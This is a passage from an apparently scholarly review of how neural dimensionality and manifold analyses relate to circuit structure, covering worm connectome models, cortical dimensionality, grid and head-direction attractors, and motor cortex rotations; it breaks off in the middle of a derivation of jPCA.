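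To test how well anatomy predicts these responses, they simulated the worm, taking connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene expression. They stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the results with the measurements. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but R² over all pairs was negative, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Agreement remained poor even when they fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the diagram.

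One reason is that neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing molecules that diffuse to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release, and the agreement with anatomy improved but was still poor. Fifty-three pairs of neurons responded in normal worms but not in the mutants. For example, the neuron RID strongly activated three types of sensory neuron to which it has no direct synapse.

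The measured kernels also predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the anatomical model did. This is good evidence that the atlas captures something about ordinary activity. But the engineered worms crawled at 0.02 mm per second, compared with a normal 0.15, and their neurons showed very little spontaneous activity during the stimulation experiments. The atlas therefore provides little evidence about whether the same stimulus has a different effect during a reversal than during forward crawling, which an account of the switches would need.

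### Fitting the wiring and the activity together

A year later the same laboratory got much better predictions from the wiring diagram. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a linear model to the stimulation recordings. In its simplest form, such a model is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + εₜ,

where x is the activity of the neurons, u the stimulation and ε noise. The entry Aᵢⱼ may differ from zero only if the diagram contains a synapse from neuron j to neuron i. The data determine its size and sign. Distant neurons can still influence each other, because the effect after two steps depends on A², whose entries add up all the two-step paths.

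In worms left out of the fitting, the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Models with the same number of connections but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the diagram did not help. So the diagram strongly constrains the worm's activity once perturbation data have supplied the strengths and signs of the connections.

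The 92% is a share of a ceiling set by how well responses in one group of worms correlate with those in another, not a share of all the variance. If that correlation were 0.5, a model at 92% of the ceiling would reach 0.46. Randi's R² counted variation between worms as error, which explains some of the difference between the two results. Variable responses could also hide part of the signalling outside synapses, as Creamer acknowledged in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025). In the same article, the neuroscientist Hannes Buelow objected that the model doesn't show researchers where the causality comes from, and suggested testing it on a well-understood part of the worm, such as the sensory system.

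Creamer, Leifer and Pillow's model is also limited as an explanation of Kato's loop because it is linear. A linear system cannot have two separate resting states, but the recorded neurons stay on a low plateau, jump to a high one and stay there. The model can therefore predict how a small disturbance spreads without containing whatever makes the worm switch.

One also cannot tell from the wiring diagram alone how a signal will spread. In *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2025) compared the communities of neurons in the wiring with those in the measured signalling. According to The Transmitter, the two sets differ across most of the brain but match in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ.

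Other researchers have tried to infer connections from activity alone. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, used 21 recordings of unperturbed neurons to estimate how much a small change in one neuron would alter another neuron's next state. To separate fast influences from slow ones, their method accounts for the activity at all the moments in between. Its results matched the wiring diagram better than those of earlier methods. This is only a partial check, though, because Randi and colleagues found many directly wired pairs that did not respond to each other. Unrecorded neurons are also a problem, because two recorded neurons can seem to influence each other when a hidden neuron drives both. Kinger and colleagues prove that this biases their estimates, but expect the bias to be modest in such a small nervous system.

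A count of dimensions is useful when the wiring is known. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a theoretical study, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found that, given the wiring, recordings from a few neurons are enough to infer the activity of the others well above chance. The inference failed without the wiring. The number of recorded neurons needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network.

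### What starts and ends a reversal

*A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a smaller model that reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forward and reversing. Its core is about 15 neurons closely tied to forward and backward movement, which receive synaptic input from more than 100 neurons. Whole-brain recordings constrain the model's parameters.

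When the modellers removed all the input, the core stopped switching. In the journal version, it settles into a steady state in which the forward neurons are more active than the reversal neurons. In this model, then, the switches depend on input from outside the core. A different core could cycle by itself, with the input only adjusting the timing, and a plot of the first three components could look the same in both cases. Silencing the input neurons in a real worm and checking whether the core kept cycling would distinguish the two.

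Researchers at MIT used perturbation to find one cause of the end of a reversal. In worms navigating by smell, the turn that follows a reversal depends on tyramine, a signalling molecule related to adrenaline. Without it, worms get stuck in reverse or fail to make the turn they had planned, as Neuroscience News reports in *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*. Kato's loop had shown that turns come after reversals, but its shape did not indicate that this step needs tyramine.

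## Mouse and monkey cortex: what the number of dimensions says about the circuit

Neurons in mammalian cortex have no individual names, unlike the worm's, and a recording of a few hundred covers a tiny fraction of the circuit. Researchers can still count the dimensions of the recorded activity, and the count is usually small. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, compiled 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, in which between 1 and 12 dimensions captured much of the variance of 20 to 993 neurons. A low count can be evidence that the wiring is specially organised to keep activity simple, but only if the experiment could have produced a higher count.

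### How a simple task caps the count

Suppose a monkey makes many reaches to a target, each lasting a time T, and researchers average the neurons' activity over the repetitions. The pattern of activity across the population takes roughly a correlation time τ to change appreciably, so its trajectory can turn into a new dimension only about T/τ times during the reach. Gao and colleagues prove that the exact cap on the number of dimensions for one reach is √(2/π) × T/τ, or about 0.8 T/τ.

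If the monkey reaches in directions all around a circle, the same argument applies to the angle. Neighbouring directions produce similar activity, and Δ is the angle over which the pattern changes appreciably. The cap for the whole task is the product of the two:

NTC = (√(2/π) × T/τ) × (√(2/π) × 2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ).

The participation ratio, which counts dimensions by how evenly they share the variance, cannot exceed the number of recorded neurons or the neural task complexity (NTC).

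Gao and colleagues applied this to two monkeys that reached in eight directions. In monkey H, T was 600 ms, τ was 126 ms and Δ was 1.82 radians. A single reach could therefore occupy at most 0.8 × 600/126 = 3.8 dimensions, and the full circle of directions could occupy at most 2.8. Their product, 10.5, was the upper limit for the task. The activity of the 109 recorded neurons had a dimensionality of 7.1. In monkey G, the limit was 8.6 and the activity of 42 neurons had a dimensionality of 4.6.

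Recording more neurons would not raise the cap. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, even the activity of all 500 million neurons in the macaque's motor cortex would have fewer than 10.5 dimensions in this task. When Gao and colleagues dropped two thirds of monkey H's neurons or half of monkey G's, the number of dimensions barely changed, both for single reaches and for the circle of directions at one moment. Gao and Ganguli (2015) had already concluded in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that richer data require more complex tasks, not many more neurons from the same brain region.

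A random surface with no structure beyond smoothness would reach the cap. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of its activity allow. That conclusion is a little strong for monkey G, whose dimensionality of 4.6 is barely more than half the cap of 8.6. The cap also takes τ and Δ as given, but the circuit helps determine how quickly its activity changes, so the cap already reflects some of the circuit's influence.

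Other experiments support the prediction that the number of dimensions depends on the task. According to *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, the dimensionality of responses in visual cortex changes systematically with the complexity of the stimulus. Perich notes that motor cortex activity also has more dimensions across a broad set of movements than in point-to-point reaching.

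The theory also implies that a plot made from a few hundred neurons can be accurate for a simple task. If the trajectories are randomly oriented relative to the axes of single neurons, the number of neurons needed to reproduce their shape grows only with the logarithm of the NTC. This assumption fails when each neuron is active in only a small part of the task, and the plot then depends on which neurons the electrodes reached.

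### Visual cortex and 2,800 photographs

Natural images vary in far more ways than reaches do. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues showed awake mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex.

Neurons respond differently each time the same picture appears, and this noise creates many small principal components of its own. To remove it, Stringer and colleagues showed every picture twice. They found the components uₖ from the responses r₁ to the first showing, projected both sets of responses onto them, and averaged the product over pictures:

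λₖ ≈ average of (uₖ · r₁)(uₖ · r₂).

Noise that is independent between the two showings averages out, which leaves the variance that the pictures reliably cause.

That variance fell roughly as 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first. A spectrum like this has no natural cutoff for counting dimensions. If 2,800 components have variances of exactly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the participation ratio is 44. The first 40 components hold half the variance, and the first 1,200 or so hold 90%. Depending on the measure, one could describe the same data as having about 40 dimensions or more than a thousand.

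Stringer and colleagues still found the 1/n pattern after filtering the pictures to remove a similar pattern in the images themselves. They explain it by the smoothness of the response, because if the variances fell much more slowly, tiny changes in a picture could dominate the response. For pictures that vary in d independent ways, they proved that the variances must fall faster than n^−(1 + 2/d), which is close to 1/n when d is large. As this predicts, the variances fell more steeply for simpler sets of pictures. The number of dimensions again reflects the richness of the input and the smoothness of the response, and many different visual computations could be compatible with both.

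The exact pattern is now in dispute. Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, developed better estimators for recordings with more neurons than trials. They found that the later components fall off faster than the early ones, so the representation has substantially fewer dimensions than the earlier analysis suggested. They also found that models of visual cortex predict the leading components more than 25% better than they predict single neurons. This is good evidence that the components are a useful summary (Humphries's weak principle), but it doesn't show that the cortex computes with them.

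### A million neurons

Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged up to one million neurons across the mouse cortex at nearly the same time. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour, but the total number of dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off.

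Ongoing activity never repeats exactly, so one cannot remove the noise by showing everything twice. Manley and colleagues used shared variance component analysis, which compares two groups of neurons instead of two showings. The researcher divides the neurons in a checkerboard pattern and the recording into training and test periods. On the training periods, the method finds pairs of patterns, uₖ in one group and vₖ in the other, whose strengths rise and fall together as much as possible. The reliable variance of a pair is then the covariance of the two strengths on the test periods:

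reliable variance = cov(X₁uₖ, X₂vₖ).

Noise confined to single neurons cannot appear in both groups, so the method excludes it. Small covariances can still arise by chance. *Dynamic neuronal ensembles encode burst-suppression revealed by cortex-wide optical-electrical interfaces* applies the same method and keeps a pair only if its variance is more than four standard deviations above the mean for data with the timing scrambled.

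Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier studies may have found few dimensions because they recorded too few neurons. That doesn't contradict the cap on dimensions for reaching, because Gao and colleagues averaged over repetitions of one simple task. Averaging removes whatever differs between repetitions, including most of the internal activity that Manley and colleagues wanted to capture.

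Manley and colleagues interpret the extra dimensions as internal variables with no immediate counterpart in behaviour. The method shows that two groups of neurons share these patterns, but it cannot show that any other part of the brain uses them.

Other researchers doubt that the growth is unbounded. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis* reanalyses published recordings from the visual and dorsal cortex of mice and finds that the number of reliable dimensions levels off as neurons are added. Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, shows that the rate of growth depends on what the analyst adds to the sample. In one recording of 11,311 neurons, Amin found that the slope of log dimensionality against log sample size was 0.25 for adding random stimuli, 0.30 for adding directions of motion in order, and 0.35 for adding neighbouring neurons.

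Much of such a slope comes from limited sampling. If a population's true participation ratio is d, then n independent samples give approximately

PR(n) = d(n − 1)/(d + n).

With d = 100, the estimated dimensionality of the same population is 33 from fifty samples and 91 from a thousand. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) presents a corrected estimator that removes this dependence on sample size, and applies it to brain recordings and to the activations of a large language model.

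### Random wiring gives the same count

The cap for reaching says how many dimensions a recording could show. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, asked how many a network would show if its wiring had no organisation at all. Their model has N = 800 neurons that follow

dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼrⱼ + fᵢ, with rᵢ = φ(hᵢ).

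Here hᵢ is the input current to neuron i, rᵢ is its firing rate, and φ is an S-shaped curve that flattens for strong currents. Each connection Jᵢⱼ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N, where g = 3. The constant fᵢ, also random, represents input from the rest of the brain in one behavioural context. Without this input, a network with g above 1 fluctuates chaotically. Increasing the input damps the fluctuations and, once it is strong enough, stops them.

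The model's count depends heavily on how long one records. For a recording time T well above the correlation time τ, Zhao and colleagues' result amounts to

1/D(T) ≈ 1/D(∞) + τ/T,

where D(∞) is the count from an endless recording. They put τ in cortex at around 100 ms and the length of a typical movement at around one second, so T/τ is about 10. A network with 100 long-run dimensions would then show 9.1, and a network with 20 would show 6.7. Even completely independent neurons would show only 10. To get close to the long-run count, T/τ has to be much larger than the number of neurons. For 800 neurons, this means keeping the context constant for much longer than 80 seconds.

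Zhao and colleagues compared the model with the motor-cortex data from Gao and colleagues. Over periods shorter than τ, the model didn't match the data, and they attribute this to details of single neurons that the model leaves out. Over longer periods, the random network produced dimension counts as low as those in the monkey data. That match requires strong input, close to the point where the fluctuations stop, which is where the theory is least reliable. Even without an exact match, the data could hardly have distinguished one kind of wiring from another, because the model's possible counts at these recording times differ by only about three dimensions.

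This does not mean that motor cortex is wired at random. The monkey's cortex controls an arm and the model network has learned no task, yet their activity can have the same number of dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore cannot explain how the cortex controls the arm.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the model with recordings from prefrontal cortex, where the number of dimensions grew with the number of task blocks. The random network again came close to the data. This comparison is looser because it treats each block as two contexts and compares a dimension count based on 80% of the variance with a participation ratio.

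They propose several measurements that would test the wiring harder. One is to increase the input to a region gradually, for example by stimulating neurons with light. In the random network, the long-run dimensionality of the fluctuations first rises by about 50% and then falls. Another is to compare the fluctuations in two contexts. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, the similarity of their orientations is

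OS = Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(Tr(Σ₁²) Tr(Σ₂²)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. OS equals 1 when the fluctuations have the same shape and orientation, and 0 when they share no directions. In the random network it drops sharply as the input grows stronger, even when the inputs in the two contexts have a correlation of 0.95 and the average responses stay similar. A circuit whose fluctuations kept their orientation would have some structure that the random network lacks. A further test is to count the dimensions of the average responses across many contexts and compare their growth with the model's prediction.

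### What a count can exclude

A participation ratio cannot exceed the number of linear dimensions the data occupy. If noise contributes little, monkey H's participation ratio of 7.1 therefore rules out any model that confines the activity to seven or fewer linear dimensions. It does not rule out a curved surface with two coordinates, and the natural candidate for reaching is such a surface, with one coordinate for time and one for direction.

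A low count rules out much less. It suggests a constraint in the circuit only when it is far below both the number of neurons and the cap set by the task. Gao and colleagues give a theoretical example of a fast network whose connections amplify a few patterns and suppress the rest, so its count stays well below the cap even in a long recording. The cap also complicates Humphries's proposed test, in which a count that levels off as neurons are added favours the view that the circuit computes with few dimensions, because in a simple task the count levels off whether or not that view is right.

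Longer recordings can reveal something about the wiring, provided that researchers look at more than one number. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, analysed 26 recordings from the visual cortex of mice that faced a blank grey screen. They use an exact formula for the participation ratio of N neurons:

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

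Here v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, m is the mean covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is the standard deviation of those covariances, all divided by the mean variance. As N grows, D levels off at 1/(m² + s²). Small recordings mislead because they hide much of the effect of s. With v² = 3, m = 0 and 300 neurons, D is 63 for s = 0.05 and 73 for s = 0.02, which would be hard to tell apart. With 10,000 neurons, D is 345 for s = 0.05 and 1,250 for s = 0.02.

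In the mouse recordings, s was far larger than m while the brain stayed in one state, and the projected number of dimensions levelled off once the population reached a few thousand neurons. The projection assumes that v, m and s stay the same as the population grows. Dahmen and colleagues tested the projection on calcium recordings from frontal cortex, where samples of 275 neurons predicted the number of dimensions for up to 10,000 neurons reasonably well. The assumption is less likely to hold for neurons spread across the whole cortex, which may be one reason why Manley and colleagues found no upper limit.

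Dahmen and colleagues then built network models with strong and weak recurrent connections. A weakly connected network with the same v and m could not reproduce the large s, so they infer that neurons in visual cortex influence one another strongly. This is consistent with the random-network result, since a random network can also be strongly connected. They also examined more than 32,000 pairs of neurons in mouse and human tissue and found the small connection patterns that, in their theory, adjust dimensionality.

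How the number of dimensions grows with the size of the recording can sometimes distinguish kinds of wiring too. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, compared recordings from macaque visual cortex with two simulated networks, one with tightly connected clusters of neurons and one without. As they added neurons and trials, the recordings behaved more like the clustered network. But clustering and strong recurrence are general properties of the connections, and circuits that perform quite different operations could share them.

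## Head-direction and grid cells: a predicted shape that was found

Rodents have neurons called head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction. One cell might fire most for north and another for south-west. Together they act as a compass that keeps working in the dark. In the 1990s theorists proposed that a circuit called a ring attractor could do this. Their models predicted the shape that the population states should form, about two decades before anyone could check it.

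*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. This set can be a single point or a continuous set such as a line or a ring.

### How a ring attractor holds and moves a direction

Imagine the neurons arranged in a circle by preferred direction, wherever they actually sit in the brain. Each neuron excites those with similar preferences and inhibits the rest. In a simple version of the model, the firing rate rᵢ of neuron i follows

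τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + [Σⱼ w(θᵢ − θⱼ) rⱼ + b]₊.

Here θᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction, τ sets how fast its activity changes, and b is the same constant input to every neuron. The brackets set negative values to zero. The connection strength w is positive when two preferred directions are close and negative when they are far apart.

Suppose a landmark briefly excites the neurons that prefer north. They excite one another, which makes up for the decay of their activity, and they suppress the neurons that prefer other directions. A bump of activity centred on north therefore remains after the landmark has gone.

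For the circuit to work as a compass, the bump also has to move when the head turns. Khona and Fiete describe the simplest way to build this, which is to use two copies of the ring. In one copy each neuron's connections reach slightly clockwise of where they otherwise would, and in the other slightly anticlockwise. While both copies are equally active, their pushes cancel. A clockwise turn excites the clockwise copy more, in proportion to the speed of the turn, which adds activity on the bump's clockwise side and removes it from the other. For a bump with profile f, this amounts to a small shift ε, because

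f(θ − ε) ≈ f(θ) − ε f′(θ).

Faster turns shift the bump faster, so its position adds up all the turns since the last landmark.

### Deriving the ring and the torus

The strength w depends only on the difference between two preferred directions. If a bump centred on north is steady, the same bump centred on any other direction must be steady too. The steady states are therefore

rᵢ = f(θᵢ − φ),

and they differ only in the angle φ. As φ runs from 0° to 360°, the population state changes smoothly and comes back to where it began. That closed loop is the predicted ring.

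Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, track location instead of direction. Each fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and within a module the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in their offset. In the attractor model, competition between neurons on a sheet produces a lattice of bumps of activity, and the animal's movement slides the whole lattice along. Once it has slid by one spacing, every bump lies where its neighbour was, so the population state is the same as before.

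This happens in two independent directions, so all the possible states fit on a rhombus where a point that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite side. Gluing one pair of opposite sides makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

One can also work out how many straight dimensions this torus should fill. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) uses a standard description of an ideal grid cell as the sum of three plane waves. For a cell with offset aᵢ, the firing rate at position x is, apart from a constant,

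rᵢ(x) = cos k₁·(x − aᵢ) + cos k₂·(x − aᵢ) + cos k₃·(x − aᵢ),

where the directions of the waves are 60° apart. Each term splits into two:

cos k·(x − aᵢ) = cos(k·x) cos(k·aᵢ) + sin(k·x) sin(k·aᵢ).

The parts that contain x are the same for every cell, so each population state is a mixture of six fixed patterns, and PCA should find six dimensions. But k₃ = k₂ − k₁, so the two angles k₁·x and k₂·x determine the weights of all six patterns, and the intrinsic dimension is two.

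### The ring in mice

In a 2019 analysis that Jazayeri and Ostojic review, Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues looked for this ring in recordings from the thalamus of seven mice as they foraged and slept. They included every recorded thalamic cell, whatever it responded to. The sessions that allowed good decoding contained only 9 to 50 neurons.

Persistent homology revealed the shape by detecting holes in a cloud of points. The method places a small ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls merge, holes appear between them and later fill in. Accidental gaps fill quickly, while the hole in the middle of a real ring lasts over a wide range of ball sizes. The mouse data had one long-lasting hole.

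Chaudhuri and colleagues then fitted a closed curve through the cloud and treated equal distances along it as equal angles. The resulting angles closely matched the measured head direction, which they had not used to fit the curve. In one mouse, position on the curve accounted for about 94% of the covariation between neurons.

The mice wandered freely, and their place, heading, speed and turning speed together varied along at least five dimensions. The states still lay close to a one-dimensional ring, so a simple task could not have produced this result. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) reports the same kind of ring in the postsubiculum, another part of the mouse head-direction system.

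### Narrow tuning and the failure of PCA

PCA often failed to show the ring in these recordings. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, explain why. A tuning curve describes how a neuron's firing depends on the variable it encodes. Suppose each neuron's tuning curve is a bell with standard deviation σ, the preferred directions are evenly spread, and the animal faces every direction equally often. The covariance of two neurons then depends only on the angle between their preferred directions, and the principal components are sine and cosine waves around the ring. The variance of a wave with k cycles is proportional to

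e^(−σ²k²), with σ in radians.

A narrow bump contains many high-frequency waves, so the variance spreads over many components. With σ = 30°, four components hold 90% of the variance, but with σ = 10°, 13 are needed. In general the number grows as 1/σ, even though the neurons still encode a single angle.

The number of components PCA needs grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. If neurons had the same 10° tuning to two circular variables, capturing 90% of the variance would take about 240 components, and with three variables it would take more than 4,000. De and Chaudhuri's results assume no noise and hold for any amount of data, so a longer recording would not lower these counts. A high count from PCA, like some of those from mouse cortex, may therefore come partly from narrow tuning and not from a large number of variables.

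Grid cells largely escape this problem, because an ideal grid pattern contains only three waves. PCA is a sensible first step for them.

### The torus in rats

A torus has many more positions than a ring, so detecting one required recording many more neurons. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 neurons from three rats and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. Most of their analyses excluded grid cells that were also tuned to head direction.

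Gardner and colleagues first applied PCA and kept six components, because the later ones were much less related to the rat's position. They then used UMAP to plot the six-dimensional data in three dimensions, where the activity of a module of 149 cells formed a recognisable doughnut. As the rat walked around its box, the population state moved smoothly over the doughnut's surface.

Since UMAP can distort shapes, Gardner and colleagues also counted holes in the six-dimensional data, using a close relative of persistent homology. A torus is one connected piece with two circular holes, one around the tube and one around the ring, and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open box, and the features lasted longer than in any of 1,000 shuffled datasets.

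The shuffling shifted each cell's spikes in time by a different random amount, which destroys every correlation between cells. Comparison with the shuffled data shows that the holes did not arise by chance, but other shapes can have the same holes. Gardner and colleagues therefore also extracted two angles from the data and compared them with the rat's location. The angles increased along directions 60° apart, as expected from the triangular lattice.

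They then put the rats on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the cells' lattices became distorted. The torus remained, and the cells kept their places on it. In the open box, for five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted firing better than the rat's actual location did. The distortion seems to arise in how the brain matches places in the room to points on the torus, rather than in the torus itself.

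### Would a circuit without an attractor look the same?

If the head-direction cells had no connections with one another and each received a direction signal from elsewhere, neuron i would still fire at the rate f(θᵢ − φ), as in the ring attractor. The population states would form the same ring, so every method of dimensionality reduction would give the same result for both circuits.

The same goes for the torus, because any set of cells with suitable grid maps will trace one as the animal walks around. The simulations in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024) produced similar grid maps from attractor networks with different internal geometries, so finding a torus is not enough to tell which geometry produced it.

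The two kinds of circuit should behave differently when the signal stops. During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreaming, the senses provide no useful information about direction, so there is no reason to expect a circuit that only relays such information to stay on the ring. In the mice, the ring during REM sleep was almost identical to the waking one, and the population state drifted around it at random. In the rats, Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, the deeper stage. The module where they found no torus in either stage had only 72 cells in the analysis, which may have been too few. In the other module where they found none during slow-wave sleep, they did find it when they analysed only the cells that fire in bursts.

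The mouse ring did change in non-REM sleep. It became a cone made up of rings of different sizes, with the smallest corresponding to almost no activity. A ring attractor can explain this if the shared input b fluctuates, because less input makes a smaller bump. Chaudhuri and colleagues reproduced the cone in a model by varying this input.

Persistence in sleep is good evidence that the brain generates the ring internally, but it does not show where. The thalamus could be relaying the state of an attractor in another region, and that attractor would also keep running during sleep. For grid cells, there is evidence against place cells as the source, though place cells fire at particular locations and could in principle drive the grid pattern. Khona and Fiete point out that grid cells keep their relationships with one another overnight, while place cells do not. Gardner and colleagues still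 allow that feedforward mechanisms may operate alongside the attractor.

Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) analysed real recordings and a simple model in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, and concluded that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus appear. How clearly the torus shows up may therefore depend on the timing of activity as well as on the connections between neurons.

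Attractor theory also predicts that a state pushed off the ring should return to it. In the mice, states away from the ring did tend to move back. Noise could explain part of this, because if a few stray spikes make one measurement land far from the ring, the next will probably be closer anyway. Deliberately moving the state is a better test, and Khona and Fiete explain how it could also help locate the attractor. If an experimenter moves a region's activity to a new point on the ring and it stays there, the region either contains the attractor or provides input to it. If the region only reads out an attractor elsewhere, its activity should return to the old point.

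### The fruit fly's compass

Researchers have done this experiment in the fruit fly, whose compass circuit is much like the one theorists drew. Its compass neurons, called E-PG neurons, branch into a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. A single bump of activity moves around this ring as the fly turns and persists when the fly stands still.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, imaged the bump in flies that flew with their heads fixed in place. When they used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring, the original disappeared and the circuit then maintained the artificial one. The ring cannot represent north and south-west at the same time (Simons Foundation, *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, 2017). A circuit that only relayed a direction from elsewhere should have gone back to the old bump. The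 loss of the original bump also fits the model, in which distant neurons inhibit one another.

The part that shifts the bump is visible in the anatomy. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) describes a second set of neurons, called P-EN neurons. E-PG neurons carry signals from the ring to a structure called the bridge, and P-EN neurons carry signals back to a slightly different place on the ring. P-EN neurons from the left half of the bridge return to a point shifted clockwise, and those from the right half to a point shifted anticlockwise. These two groups are the two offset copies in the model.

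Stimulating these neurons also affects behaviour in the expected way. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), brief stimulation of P-EN neurons made the bump jump while the fly was walking in a steady direction. If the fly steers by the bump, it should act as if it had been turned off course. The flies typically made a compensating turn shortly afterwards, and in 40% of trials this brought the bump back to its original position.

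*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that the connections between the main cell types follow the same pattern all the way around the ring. The model requires this because w may depend only on the difference between two directions. The bridge has two ends, which could leave a gap in the ring, but the wiring diagram shows additional neurons there that may join the ends.

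Some connections are less certain. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (2018) stimulated one cell type at a time and recorded the responses of others. It found strong support for the connection from one type of P-EN neuron to E-PG neurons, but the connection in the other direction may run through a third cell type. The role of another recurrent type, the P-EG neurons, remained unclear.

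The evidence from mice and flies is complementary. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) notes that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between mammalian head-direction cells. In the fly the connections are known, but Khona and Fiete say that researchers still need to work out the full set of population states and its dimension. They add that the insect circuit may also help track position in two dimensions, in which case a ring would not describe all its activity.

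### Why the theory had to come first

Chaudhuri and colleagues recovered the angle from neural activity alone, so their method could in principle reveal an unknown variable. It would not reveal what the angle represented or how the circuit kept track of it. The ring found during sleep was informative because biologists already knew about head direction from recordings of single neurons, and theorists had worked out how a circuit that could keep track of it would behave in other conditions. Without the theory, the ring would have been equally compatible with a circuit that only passed the angle on from elsewhere.

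Finding the torus also depended on choices that a researcher without the theory would have had little reason to make. Grid cells made up only about 8% to 26% of the neurons in each recording. Gardner and colleagues first used the rats' movements to identify these cells and sorted them into modules, because the attractor models treat each module as a separate network. If they had mixed the modules together, they would have needed even more cells to find any structure. They also had to know that it was worth counting the holes in the shape formed by the activity.

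In the fly, the theory helped researchers recognise the mechanism. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* proposed that the offset between P-EN and E-PG neurons moves the bump, and noted that this mechanism closely resembled earlier model networks. Someone who did not know those models might have taken the offset for a minor irregularity in the wiring, just as someone who did not know what an adder is might fail to recognise one in a microprocessor.

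Researchers can now use the known shape to find grid cells where behaviour would not reveal them. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a torus in neural activity from mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. These mice could move only forwards or backwards, so a map of where each cell fired could not have shown a two-dimensional lattice.

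## Reaching movements: rotations in motor cortex

When a monkey reaches for a target, the population state in its motor cortex rotates through part of a circle, in the same direction whichever way the arm moves. Theorists had derived the head-direction ring from a specific circuit before anyone saw it, but they had no such circuit for this rotation, the best-known picture from motor cortex. Since 2012, researchers have argued about whether the rotation reveals how the cortex generates movement or mostly reflects smooth activity and neurons that fire in sequence.

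The traditional view is that each neuron in motor cortex represents some parameter of the movement, such as the velocity of the hand. Single neurons fit this view badly, because their firing rises and falls several times during one reach, and the reach a neuron fires most for while the monkey prepares to move barely predicts the one it fires most for during the movement. The alternative is to treat the cortex as a dynamical system, in which the population's current state and any input determine its next state.

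### Finding a rotation with jPCA

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of such a system in nine datasets from four monkeys. Each dataset included 27 to 108 kinds of reach, some straight and some curved around barriers, and the monkeys had a delay before each reach to prepare. The researchers averaged each neuron's firing rate over many repetitions of the same reach.

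They then applied a method they had designed for the purpose, called jPCA. It starts with 200 ms of activity from around the moment when preparation gives way to movement. From each neuron's activity at each moment, the analyst subtracts that neuron's average over all the reaches, which leaves only what differs between them. PCA reduces the result to six components. The next step fits one rule to every reach and every moment:

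dx/dt = Mx, with Mᵀ = −M.

Here x is the six-number state, and M is a table that converts the state into its rate of change. The condition Mᵀ = −M makes M skew-symmetric, and a skew-symmetric table can only produce rotation. To see why, consider how the state's squared distance from the origin changes:

d(xᵀx)/dt = 2xᵀMx.

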